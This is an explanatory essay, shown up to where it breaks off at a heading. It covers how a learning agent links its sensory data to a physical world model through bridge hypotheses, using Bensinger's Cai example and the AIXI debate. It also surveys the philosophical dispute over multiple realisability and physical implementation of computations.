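Counting the list's length solves the problem of the apricot, but only once there is enough data. A group of four colours has 3⁴ = 81 possible values, so it takes about 6.3 bits to write down. Cai's first four groups take about 25 bits, so a bare list may well be shorter than either A or B at that stage. But the list grows by 6.3 bits with every group, and after a hundred groups it is over 630 bits long, while the length of A has not changed. The list also doesn't help predict the next group, because for any list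 that matches the data so far, 80 others match equally well but continue with a different group.

If bridges have to be too simple, the agent will believe in a world made of objects just like its own mental states. For Cai, this would be a world of cyan, yellow and magenta patches that come and go, with a bridge that pairs each existing patch with an experience of it. The physics would then have to contain all the complexity, as a law that directly describes the sequence of colours.

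The summed prior is less effective against this extreme. Cai's data are so sparse that "after the first group, alternate these two" may be the shortest hypothesis, and it makes the same prediction as A for step 5. Positing hidden objects makes a hypothesis shorter only when the data are rich. Someone who walks around a house has thousands of views of it, and a law that connected the views directly would have to describe how each one changes into the next. A shorter hypothesis, with a solid house and the rules of perspective, covers all of them, including views from places where the person has never stood. An agent with one light sensor and a short memory may never gather enough data for hidden objects to shorten its hypothesis.

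### Bridge axioms

Engineers could avoid these difficulties by giving the agent the correct bridge axiom, Bensinger's term for a bridge principle that the agent holds with certainty and cannot revise. He objects that the engineers themselves are not certain which bridge is correct, because they do not know the final physics. Preventing the agent from revising its bridge would not justify its certainty. The agent's hardware may also change.

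The light-sensor robot shows why an agent needs to be able to revise its bridge hypothesis. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a technician has fitted an inverting sensor, which returns a 1 in the dark with probability 0.90 instead of 0.10. The robot has a reliable clock, and at midnight it receives three 1s in a row. If the errors are independent, each 1 favours the inverted bridge by a factor of 9, so all three together favour it by a factor of 729. The prior odds were 99 to 1 against inversion, so the robot should now assign it a probability of about 0.88.

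If the robot holds the normal bridge as an axiom, it assigns inversion a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. It then has to explain the three 1s in some other way, perhaps by doubting its clock or concluding that the sun shines at midnight. The error in its bridge therefore causes an error in its physics, and more data of the same sort will reinforce that error.

An agent that is uncertain about its bridge hypothesis can still go wrong if all its candidates are of one narrow kind. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes two abstract computers, Alice (the agent) and Everett (the rest of the world), that take turns sending each other a bit. Alice considers four hypotheses about Everett: he always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her last bit or reverses it. If she sends a 1 and receives a 1, two hypotheses survive with a probability of 0.5 each. Alice updates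 correctly about Everett's program, but she never considers that he might affect her except by sending a bit, whereas a real environment can also erase an agent's memory or crush its processor.

To represent such events, an agent needs bridge hypotheses that link its data to its own hardware. Bensinger therefore redraws Cai as a block of nine tiles inside a 9×9 grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. This Cai can learn that the colours it experiences depend on the left-hand tile, and so predict that damage there will spoil its data. Its bridge hypotheses can also predict that a modification will replace its colours with smells, or that an anvil will leave it with no experiences. They can cover data from inside the machine too, such as a sense of how much memory is in use.

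### What no amount of data can settle

We can use evidence to distinguish A from B because they make different predictions. But many combinations of a physical hypothesis and a bridge hypothesis always make the same predictions as each other, and there is a simple method for constructing them.

Take any hypothesis with initial probabilities P₀(s), a transition function T(s, a, s′) and a bridge β(o | s), where s is now the state of the world at one step. Let φ be a one-to-one map that gives every state a new label. Then build a second hypothesis from the first:

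P₀*(φ(s)) = P₀(s)

T*(φ(s), a, φ(s′)) = T(s, a, s′)

β*(o | φ(s)) = β(o | s)

To find the probability of a series of observations o₁, o₂, o₃ under the first hypothesis, given the actions taken, we add up one product for every possible history of states:

Σ P₀(s₁) β(o₁ | s₁) T(s₁, a₁, s₂) β(o₂ | s₂) T(s₂, a₂, s₃) β(o₃ | s₃)

For each of these histories, the second hypothesis has a matching history φ(s₁), φ(s₂), φ(s₃). By construction, every factor in its product equals the corresponding factor in the original. Because φ is one-to-one, each history is counted exactly once, so the two sums are equal. The same holds for any number of steps and any choice of actions, so experiments cannot distinguish the two hypotheses any better than passive observation can.

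Cai's grid has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible states, and any reshuffling of them gives a rival to Hypothesis A that predicts exactly the same colours. Description length rules out nearly all the rivals, because a typical reshuffling takes about 250,000 bits to write down. It also destroys the rule that tiles affect only their neighbours. But some rivals are as short as A. If we swap "black" and "white" everywhere in A, in the laws as well as the bridge, its length stays at 35 bits, so neither the data nor the prior favours one version over the other.

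The swapped version is a rival hypothesis only if something besides the laws and the bridge, such as a goal, fixes what labels like "black" mean to Cai. Otherwise, the two versions are the same hypothesis in different words. For example, Bensinger imagines that Cai's designers want as many grey tiles as possible. If Cai's model has grey and white swapped, Cai will predict every colour correctly but fill its world with white tiles.

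Cai needs a bridge if it wants grey tiles, but not if it only wants to predict colours. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that bridges are only a convenience, because there are many equivalent models and Cai would lose nothing by writing its whole hypothesis as a program that predicts colours and contains no tiles. But a goal about grey tiles would have nothing to refer to in that program.

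### Recovering latent variables

Machine-learning researchers face the relabelling problem when they train a neural network to recover the hidden quantities behind its images, such as the position, speed and lighting of an object. They call these quantities latent variables, z, and write the image as x = g(z), where the function g is unknown. The latent variables are identifiable if every network that fully meets the training objective recovers them, up to some known ambiguity. Without extra assumptions, the ambiguity is very large. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that two models can fit the same observations even though their latent variables differ by an arbitrary transformation.

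Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) show in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, for one class of worlds, the best possible LeJEPA network recovers the latent variables z up to a rotation or reflection. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar outputs for related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, while requiring its outputs overall to follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with no preferred direction. The proof assumes that the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each has a correlation of ρ with its own next value. An output that is linear in the latent variables then has a correlation of ρ between successive frames, while a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. For ρ = 0.9, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the outputs less alike, so the best possible network outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation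 or reflection. They also prove that, among worlds with independent latent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that act, and extends it to the dynamics, as long as the agent's past actions varied enough in each state. The paper also proves the converse, that any rotation of the latent variables, with the dynamics rotated to match, achieves the same minimum error. This is the relabelling argument restricted to rotations, because the assumption of a Gaussian world excludes the other relabellings, as description length did for Cai.

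The leftover rotation is harmless for some goals. Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent can plan perfectly well with rotated variables if rotation doesn't change its cost function, as when the cost is the distance from the origin. Rotation does matter for a goal like "make the lamp brighter", because a learned variable may be an equal mixture of the lamp's brightness and its position. *DSReg* (2026) therefore aims to recover each latent variable separately. Some variables may be impossible to recover from images. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) gives mass, charge and internal temperature as examples of quantities that pixels do not directly show, and proves that if two latent states produce the same image, no readout from the image can tell them apart.

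### Does AIXI already have a bridge?

Another commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that AIXI already has bridge hypotheses, because its programs include instructions for reading its data off a simulated world. Let S(t) be the state of the universe at time t. AIXI needs a function f that finds, within S(t), the machine running AIXI and returns that machine's input bits. AIXI then predicts f(S(t)). The commenter calls f AIXI's phenomenological bridge. Different programs contain different versions of f, and AIXI reweights them as data arrive. Its prior is also about right, because a program made of a physics followed by reading instructions is about as long as the two parts added together.

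Bensinger answers in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. He argues that AIXI has only a rigid bridge axiom, which equates its experiences with a program's printed output. If a program prints a 3, AIXI cannot consider whether the 3 it senses is identical to a particular string of bits inside the program.

The commenter seems to be right about prediction. AIXI always assumes that a program's output is AIXI's own input, but f can apply any reading rule before the program prints anything. However, AIXI can't recognise f as a description of itself. In the commenter's own example, the simplest f might be "the electric field at these points", where the points are the positions of some capacitors that store the input. If someone smashes the capacitors, the field at those points still has a value, so f, which was consistent with all the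 earlier data, keeps supplying predictions for a machine that no longer exists.

Xia objects that AIXI could learn otherwise, since its programs can contain detailed models of its hardware. But those models cannot be complete, because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. It considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is not computable even in that weak sense. Xia replies that human mathematicians use abstractions to reason about uncomputable things, and a program could do the same. Bensinger grants that such a program may be somewhere in AIXI's collection, but he doubts that AIXI would give it much weight, because for any program that predicts an end to all experience, there is a simpler one that matches the data so far and predicts that experience will continue.

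One reader of the dialogue suggests a way around this for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of its programs. Several of these machines would share a room and read each other's data. The shortest program for all the data together might compute every machine in the same way, including the one doing the reading. That machine would then have found a general bridge by compression. A second reader objects that when an anvil destroys one machine, the others only receive new input, which gives them no reason to expect their own input to stop. Neither reader proves the point, but the suggestion at least shows that a preference for short programs can favour one bridge that covers many machines over a separate bridge for each.

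### Would a complete physics make bridges unnecessary?

If everything is physical, an agent's sensations are physical too. An agent that fully understood the world would understand them along with everything else, and it is natural to expect that its beliefs about sensations would merge into its beliefs about matter, with no bridge left over. Bensinger takes up this objection in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*

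He replies that the division lies in how the agent works and implies nothing about what the world is made of. One universe can contain an agent with two kinds of representation, just as one Earth can contain animals with two legs. Any agent that learns needs one process that supplies new information and another that holds the beliefs to be revised. Without new information, Cai would never change its picture of its grid. Without beliefs, it would see colours and expect nothing. If it had both processes but no bridge between them, it would collect colours but never use them to revise its beliefs.

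An agent needs bridge hypotheses even if it uses the same words for what it sees and for what is in the world. If Cai believed in cyan, yellow and magenta tiles instead of black, white and grey ones, it would still have to connect the cyan it sees with the cyan it believes is out there, because a tile may look different from what it is. *Bridge Collapse* opens with a program that lacked distinctions of this sort. TALE-SPIN, a story generator from 1976, treated gravity as a character that moves things. When Henry Ant fell into a river in one story, gravity was therefore in the river with him. Henry had a friend to rescue him, but gravity drowned because it had no friends and could not swim.

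Better physics can make the bridge very short, as the objection says. An AI might decode its visual field into binary data, examine its own transistors under a microscope and find that each is at either a positive or a negative voltage. Once it knew which transistors were its own, it would only have to settle whether a positive voltage goes with a 1 or a 0. The bridge would then be a single bit, apart from the locator, which raises its own problems. Even complete physics would not settle that bit, because the term "1" is missing from the premises, as in Nagel's reply to Laplace. Bensinger allows for one possible exception, updateless decision theory, in which the agent never revises its beliefs.

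### Sensor channels

Under hypothesis B, a puzzling colour arises because grey tiles to the north look cyan. This belongs to the bridge, though it sounds like a physical fault in a sense organ, only because Cai models itself as a plain black tile with no parts. The bridge therefore has to cover everything between a neighbouring tile and a colour. If Cai modelled its northern sensor as a physical thing, the fault would move into its physics, and the bridge would run from the state of the sensor's last component to the colour. The total number of bits might hardly change. Where the physics stops and the bridge begins depends on how finely an agent models its own body.

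A sensor channel is the physical route from the world to the agent's input. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, calls such channels "bridge interfaces" and gives a detailed theory of them. The agent controls one side of each interface, such as the direction of a camera, and the world controls the other, such as whether something blocks the view. The observation is a function of the state of the world, both sides of the interface and some noise. Csaky measures the shortfall in sensing as the number of bits the agent still lacks about the relevant hidden facts after all its observations. A shortfall of four bits could mean, for example, that sixteen equally likely possibilities remain.

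An agent can often reduce the shortfall by acting. In one of Csaky's test problems, the agent has to identify a four-bit fact, but the useful sensor works only after a preparatory action that reveals nothing by itself. A planner that values only immediate information assigns that action no value, and it guesses correctly 6.2 per cent of the time, or one in sixteen. An algorithm that also rewards gaining access to informative sensors succeeds every time. These results are exact calculations for small finite worlds, in which the agent already has a correct model of the interface.

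That last condition separates a channel from a bridge hypothesis. Csaky's agent knows which function turns the state of the world into its observations and is uncertain only about the world, whereas Cai is uncertain about the function as well. A robot can improve its channel by wiping a dirty lens, but a clean lens will not correct a wrong belief about whether a high voltage means 1 or 0. A robot with that belief would still read every bit backwards, even if its data determined the voltage perfectly.

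A new camera changes only the channel through which an agent receives observations, and an agent that understands physics well can work out the effect on its data. A new kind of memory or processor is harder to allow for, because it replaces the states that the agent's bridge hypothesis refers to. Bensinger worries that a bridge framework suited to one kind of brain might fail to predict what the agent would experience if its visual cortex were extended onto new hardware.

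## Multiple realisability and the case against bridge principles

A bridge hypothesis that refers to transistors stops applying when the agent moves to hardware without any. Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty in the 1960s. Several had proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Hilary Putnam objected that an octopus can feel pain, although its brain is very different from a human's. Jerry Fodor extended the objection to economics and other sciences, and many philosophers concluded that there are no general bridge laws between these sciences and physics.

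### Functionalism

Functionalism holds that a mental state's kind is determined by what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, usually results from injury and leads to a belief that something hurts, a desire for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing a limb. On this view, any state with this role is pain, whatever the creature is made of. The kind of physical state that has this role in a particular creature is a realiser of pain. Multiple realisability is the thesis that one higher-level state can have many kinds of realiser.

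Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, makes the idea precise with a simple type of machine. A probabilistic automaton has several internal states and a machine table. For every combination of state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the machine's movements. Here is a very small table for an imaginary robot with a heat sensor, in which every probability is 1:

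| State | Input | Next state | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | no heat | calm | none |
| calm | heat | alert | none |
| alert | heat | alert | back away |
| alert | no heat | calm | none |

Heat makes a calm robot "alert", further heat then makes it back away, and the alert state ends when the heat does. Being alert consists of nothing more than this, so an electrical relay, a transistor or a nerve cell could serve equally well.

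An organism that can feel pain needs a much richer table. Putnam thinks the organism must have something like preferences and an ability to learn, as well as sense organs that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives one of a special set of inputs, all of which rank low in its preferences. It also must not have parts with suitable tables of their own, so a swarm of bees does not count as a single organism in pain. Putnam assumes a physical description of the sense organs and limbs, but only the table identifies the inputs and internal states. A functional description of the light-sensor robot would likewise specify what a 1 does to its beliefs without mentioning 2 volts. Functionalists still have to explain when a physical system really has a given table, since Putnam admits that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description.

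### The argument against reduction

In the easiest reductions, each higher-level kind matches one physical kind. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 2021) gives the example of cooks, who know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist can derive this by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

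Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, takes this one-to-one pattern as the standard for every reduction. Suppose a higher-level science has the law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. To reduce it, we need a physical kind P₁ that always goes with S₁, a physical kind P₂ that always goes with S₂, and a law of physics that P₁ events bring about P₂ events. Putnam, Fodor and Ned Block, who wrote a paper with Fodor in 1972, all contributed to the argument that this is usually impossible:

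1. A higher-level science reduces to physics only if a bridge law pairs each kind in its laws with one physical kind.
2. Mental kinds, and many other higher-level kinds, have physically unlike realisers.
3. A list of unlike realisers joined by "or" is not a physical kind and cannot figure in a law.
4. Therefore the sciences of these kinds do not reduce to physics.

Putnam argued only against the theory that mental states are brain states. To defend that theory for pain, someone would have to find a physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, but that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. The theory covers every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical realisers in octopuses and mammals. Block and Fodor added that we classify many ordinary things by what they do. A mousetrap, for example, can use a spring, a cage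 or glue.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains cheaper metal, people spend the cheap one and hoard the other. Fodor grants that every payment is a physical event. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and a physical description that covered all of these would be "wildly disjunctive". A bridge law would also have to cover every possible kind of money, including kinds nobody has invented. Fodor writes that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if one physical kind matched them all.

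This is compatible with everything being physical. A token is an individual instance of a type, so the string "1 1 2" contains three numeral tokens but only two types. Fodor accepts token physicalism, the view that every individual event a science describes is a physical event, but he denies that each type of event in economics or psychology must match a type of event in physics.

### Do bridges have to run both ways?

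Robert Richardson answered in 1979 by pointing out that Ernest Nagel had allowed one-way bridge principles, so a human brain state and an octopus brain state can each be sufficient for pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that this reply does not refute Putnam's argument against the theory that pain is identical to a brain state.

The value of Richardson's reply depends on what we want to derive. Suppose the law is "everything with P has Q", A₁ and A₂ each realise P, and B₁ and B₂ each realise Q. Suppose also that, according to physics, A₁ leads to B₁ and A₂ to B₂. If we know that a particular thing has A₁, one-way bridges are enough. We can infer that it has P, and that it will have B₁ and therefore Q.

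However, one-way bridges do not prove the law for everything with P unless we also know that A₁ and A₂ are the only realisers of P.

### A separate bridge for each species

David Lewis offered another reply in 1969, in his review of the book containing Putnam's paper. The claims that there is only one winning lottery number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 are consistent if 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later gave such local reductions a standard form: if a creature has physical structure S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P, with a different P for each S.

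The history of physics seems to support Lewis and Kim. In an ideal gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The molecules of a solid can only vibrate around fixed positions, the particles of a plasma are no longer whole molecules, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, because it can contain radiation. Yet most philosophers still treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

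Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, sympathises with reduction but objects that local reductions leave out what all pains have in common. Kim answered that they all fall under the concept of pain, but this leaves open what makes the concept apply to them. Pober suggests looking for a shared core inside mechanisms that otherwise differ. A liquid-crystal screen and an old cathode-ray television work differently, but both show a picture by lighting up pixels. A bridge principle could refer only to the pixels.

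Local reductions may also have to be very narrow in scope. Injury, learning and development can change which neural structures perform a task in one person's brain, and Terence Horgan has suggested that a mental state might have several realisers in one person at a single moment. A bridge that applied to only one person at one time would be useless for predicting anything about other people or other times. But variety among realisers does not by itself make bridges this narrow. The molecules of a gas are in a new arrangement at every instant, and one bridge covers all the arrangements because it refers only to the molecules' average energy.

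Physicists can even cover gases, solids and radiation with one formula:

1/T = dS/dE

Here E is a body's energy and S is its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it can have. The body's volume stays fixed. When two bodies touch, energy flows to the one whose entropy rises more per joule, until the two rates are equal. The formula defines temperature by its role in determining which way heat flows, without reference to molecules. Temperature therefore has a short, general bridge principle even though very different physical systems realise it. That principle is closer to functionalism than to the proposal that pain is a particular state of the brain.

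### What is wrong with "or"?

Fodor must explain why a list of realisers cannot appear in a law. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) thinks there is no good reason to exclude such lists. In his derivation, P occurs exactly when A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ does, Q occurs exactly when B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ does, and each A leads to the corresponding B. The law "if P then Q" follows, and Sober does not see why the use of "or" should stop the derivation from explaining the law.

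Sober also points out that ordinary laws can contain hidden lists. The law that water boils above 100 °C, at a certain pressure, covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. The word "above" abbreviates this list, and a single letter could equally abbreviate "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". A defender of Fodor can respond that water boils by the same process at each of these temperatures, whereas the realisers of P may lead to Q in different ways. Sober accepts the difference but does not see why it should keep a list out of a law. Fodor himself concedes that the ban on lists is not mandatory, but warns that without it we lose our account of what a scientific kind is. Sober replies that this would make lifting the ban inconvenient but does not show that the ban is correct.

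Putnam had a different complaint, which was that physical detail makes explanations worse. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The shapes and sizes explain this, and a description of every molecule would add only clutter. Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation, and that the detail is sometimes what we need. Suppose cigarette smoke causes cancer through one of two ingredients, with different risks. The risk for smokers in general is then an average:

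P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A₁) P(A₁ | smoking) + P(cancer | A₂) P(A₂ | smoking)

If A₁ carries a risk of 20 per cent and A₂ a risk of 5 per cent (both figures are invented), and 60 per cent of cigarettes contain A₁ while the rest contain A₂, the average risk is 14 per cent. If manufacturers reduce the share of A₁ to 20 per cent, the average falls to 8 per cent, though neither ingredient has become safer. A doctor who knows only the average will make poor predictions for any particular smoker, and for smokers as a group once the mixture changes.

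A bridge principle can also go out of date. If several types of sensor are in use and an agent records only how often "the sensor" returns a 1 in daylight, that frequency will become inaccurate when the proportions of the sensor types change.

### Kim's jade argument

In 1992 Kim used Fodor's reasoning against psychology itself. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures. Suppose a jeweller has examined a million green pieces of jade and then learns that all of them were jadeite. Those pieces are strong evidence that the next piece of jadeite will be green, but not that a piece of nephrite will be. "Jade" is therefore a poor category for general laws. Kim argued that if the realisers of pain differ as much as Fodor claims, studies of human pain are equally poor evidence about pain in other creatures, and pain is no more a scientific kind than the list of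 its realisers is.

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the jeweller at first thinks that each mineral is as likely as not to be green. With probability c, a shared cause gives both minerals the same colour, and otherwise their colours are independent. Once the jeweller knows that jadeite is green,

P(nephrite is green | jadeite is green) = c + (1 − c)/2

The million pieces leave the probability for nephrite at 0.5 if c is 0, but raise it to 0.9 if c is 0.8. Kim's conclusion about pain depends on c being small, and the physical differences between the realisers do not alone establish that it is.

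Sober's treatment of confirmation fits well with Kim's. If we know that something has P exactly when it has one of P's realisers, any evidence that it has P is equally good evidence that it has one of the realisers. Fodor therefore cannot easily hold that evidence carries over between instances of pain but not between instances of "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". It carries over for both or for neither, and we have to examine each case to find out which. Colin Klein found little carry-over in materials science, where discoveries about brittle steel rarely hold for brittle glass.

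Woodward (2023), in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, gives a condition that helps explain the difference between good and bad cases. Physical details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them makes no difference to it once the higher-level variables are fixed. The peg's molecules meet this condition, because they do not affect which hole it fits once we know its shape and size. The ingredients of the smoke do not meet it, because they still affect the risk of cancer once we know that someone smokes. Woodward stresses that conditional irrelevance comes in degrees and holds only for particular outcomes. For instance, once a robot has received a 1, whether a wire or a glass fibre carried the signal may not affect its next belief, but it greatly affects what will happen if water gets into the sensor.

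### Does multiple realisation actually occur?

Putnam and Fodor relied mostly on what seems possible or likely. Since the late 1990s, several philosophers have argued that actual cases of multiple realisation are rarer than Putnam and Fodor supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argue that we count human pain and octopus pain as the same state because we describe them roughly, but count the brains as different because we describe them in detail. They argue that minds and brains match much better when we describe both at the same level of detail. They add that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision by studying monkeys, and that this works because the mechanisms are similar.

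John Bickle finds molecular similarities between much more distant species. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chemical pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering one protein in it, experimenters have bred animals that still form short-term memories but cannot make them last. Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins in this pathway differ between species.

Lawrence Shapiro has a more general objection, which he illustrates with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realisers in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew do work differently, but Shapiro argues that they therefore belong to different kinds, and that there is almost nothing to say about both except that they remove corks.

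Shapiro later set out a stricter test for multiple realisation with Thomas Polger. Two systems must perform the same function in different ways, and the differences must do more than make one perform slightly better or worse than the other. A mechanical watch with a slightly longer spring may run slow, but it is not a new way of telling the time, whereas a digital watch is. Polger and Shapiro apply the test to an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the function was the same. They accept that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass the test. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they conclude that natural cases exist but are "relatively uncommon".

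In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf answers with a detailed case from early vision. When a dark area shades gradually into a light one, people see an extra dark stripe where the shading begins and an extra bright one where it ends. The standard explanation for these stripes, called Mach bands, is lateral inhibition, in which each active light receptor dampens the signals of its neighbours. Suppose seven receptors in a row receive light of brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30, with the same brightness continuing beyond each end. If each signal loses a tenth of the brightness at each of its two neighbours, the outputs are 8, 8, 7, 16, 25, 24 and 24. The dip to 7 and the peak of 25 correspond to the dark and bright stripes.

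Any material that can carry out this subtraction will produce the same pattern. In the compound eye of the horseshoe crab, a seemingly random tangle of nerve fibres does this, using histamine as a chemical messenger. A mammal's retina has orderly layers with many more types of cell, and its inhibitory cells use a different messenger, GABA, as well as direct electrical connections. Engineers have built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, which have no chemical messengers. Weiskopf argues that these mechanisms differ in far more than how strongly they inhibit, so they meet the demand for really different realisers. He acknowledges that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, but the inhibition would still have several realisers.

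Another of his examples is a circuit of three types of neuron that produces a digestive rhythm in lobsters. Researchers simulated the circuit with many different combinations of connections, and 452,516 of these closely matched the rhythm of real lobsters. In a separate experiment, a team replaced one neuron in a living circuit with an electronic one, and the circuit could still produce the normal rhythm.

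Weiskopf's cases are counterexamples to Shapiro's claim that only dull generalisations hold across different realisers. Lateral inhibition sharpens edges wherever it occurs, and biologists use it to explain what several species see. But lateral inhibition is a component of vision. The case for interesting generalisations about whole mental states, such as pain, is weaker because nobody has a comparably exact description of what pain does.

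Artificial neural networks may provide better evidence about complex abilities. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call them the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities realised in another material. Besides observing good performance, researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and this structure seems to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour. Bechtel and Mundale could respond that a network has the same "brain areas" as a person if its parts have the same functions. McGrath and Russin reply that neurons or silicon could then equally realise a brain area, as Putnam and Fodor maintained.

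McGrath and Russin also deny that the success of brain research shows that a capacity's realisers are similar. Chess can be realised in many ways, including with coconuts on a beach. Yet someone who did not know the rules could infer from an ordinary set that the eight pieces in the front row are probably of one type, because they have the same size and shape. Physical details can be good clues to a function even when other realisers lack them. We can therefore learn about human vision from research on monkeys without concluding that every creature or machine that sees must work like a monkey. McGrath and Russin allow that proving a network has the same capacity as a person, rather than a similar one, will take more detailed work.

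In *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, Rupert (2022) doubts how the whole dispute is framed, because scientists do not confine their models to separate levels. A single neuroscience model may include both the chemistry inside a neuron and the pattern of activity among many neurons. If there are no separate levels, Rupert argues, it is hard to say what multiple realisation is a relation between.

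Much of this dispute does not matter for the light-sensor robot, because engineers already deliberately store or send the same bit as a voltage in a wire, a pulse of light in a fibre or a patch of magnetism on a disk. Even if natural minds turned out to have very uniform realisers, an agent whose program can move between machines would still have to deal with varied ones.

### What an agent needs from a bridge

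To predict its observations, an agent needs only a one-way rule from physical states to observations, and multiple realisability poses no problem for such a rule. On Sober's definition, anything with one of the realisers A₁ to Aₙ necessarily has the higher-level property P. Each complete physical state therefore determines whether P is present, and many different physical states give the same answer, so the thesis itself implies a many-to-one map from physical states to higher-level ones.

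Suppose the robot knows that either a voltage above 2 volts on a wire or a pulse in a glass fibre gives it a 1, but not which sensor a technician has installed. Let R₁ be the set of all world states s that give it a 1. A hypothesis h about the physical world then predicts

P(o = 1 | h) = sum of P(s | h) over every s in R₁

If h assigns a probability of 0.6 to a high voltage, 0.3 to a pulse in the fibre and 0.1 to neither, the robot should expect a 1 with probability 0.9. If a 1 arrives, by Bayes' rule the probability that it came through the wire is 2/3, and the probability that it came through the fibre is 1/3. The calculation does not depend on whether "high voltage or pulse" is a natural kind.

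The states in R₁ may have to include much of the robot's surroundings. A voltage is this robot's observation partly because of what the wire connects to, just as a piece of paper is money partly because of how people treat it. Including the surroundings makes the map harder to write down, but it is still a map from physical states.

The main difficulty is with realisers that the agent has not met. Fodor allows that an immortal physicist could list every physical form of money "when the whole show is over", but an agent has to choose its actions long before then. If the robot's bridge lists only the wire and the fibre, and its owner moves the program to a machine that stores bits as patches of magnetism, nothing in the list connects those patches to a 1. The robot could add a third entry once it had evidence about the new machine, but it could not use the list to decide beforehand whether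 to agree to the move. Each new entry also makes the hypothesis longer, which lowers its prior probability.

A short rule that covered the new machine in advance would have to define observations without mentioning volts or glass, just as 1/T = dS/dE defines temperature without mentioning what a system is made of. It would have to identify a 1 by its effects on the rest of the robot, such as raising the robot's confidence that there is daylight and making it more likely to open the solar panel, without listing the physical parts that produce those effects.

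## When a physical state realises an observation

A rule that identifies a 1 by its effects is useful on new hardware only if an agent can tell whether the hardware has a state with those effects. This is part of the general problem of telling when a physical system implements, or carries out, a computation. Given a physical description of a machine and a table like the one for the calm and alert robot, a test for implementation would have to determine whether the machine implements that table and, if so, which of its physical states count as "alert".

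### Labelling a rock

By the simplest test, a system carries out a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. This is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Putnam's papers of the 1960s.

A rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. An automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we label r₁ and r₃ as A, and r₂ and r₄ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so on the simple mapping account it runs the automaton.

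We could have produced any other series of four letters the same way. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four states with two letters, and each gives a different series. If we use 1 and 0 instead of A and B, the rock can "receive" any data we like. This test is therefore no use in a bridge principle, because the state r₁ would be a 1 under one labelling and a 0 under another, and the agent would have no definite value for P(o | r₁).

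Putnam generalised the argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out step by step. Putnam takes any ordinary object from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing the object slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. The set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₁, therefore doesn't overlap with the sets for the other six minutes, s₂ to s₇. To make the object run through the state sequence ABABABA, Putnam defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The same method works for every finite automaton without inputs. John Searle argued more briefly in 1990 that his wall, under the right interpretation, implements the word processor WordStar.

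Putnam had helped to found functionalism, but he now rejected its computational form. If having a mind means running the right automaton, and every rock runs every automaton, then every rock has a mind.

He claimed less about automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't back away from heat. But he argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If so, we could not distinguish a robot that forms a belief about daylight and then opens its panel from one with a wire running straight from the sensor to the panel's motor.

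### Transitions that did not happen

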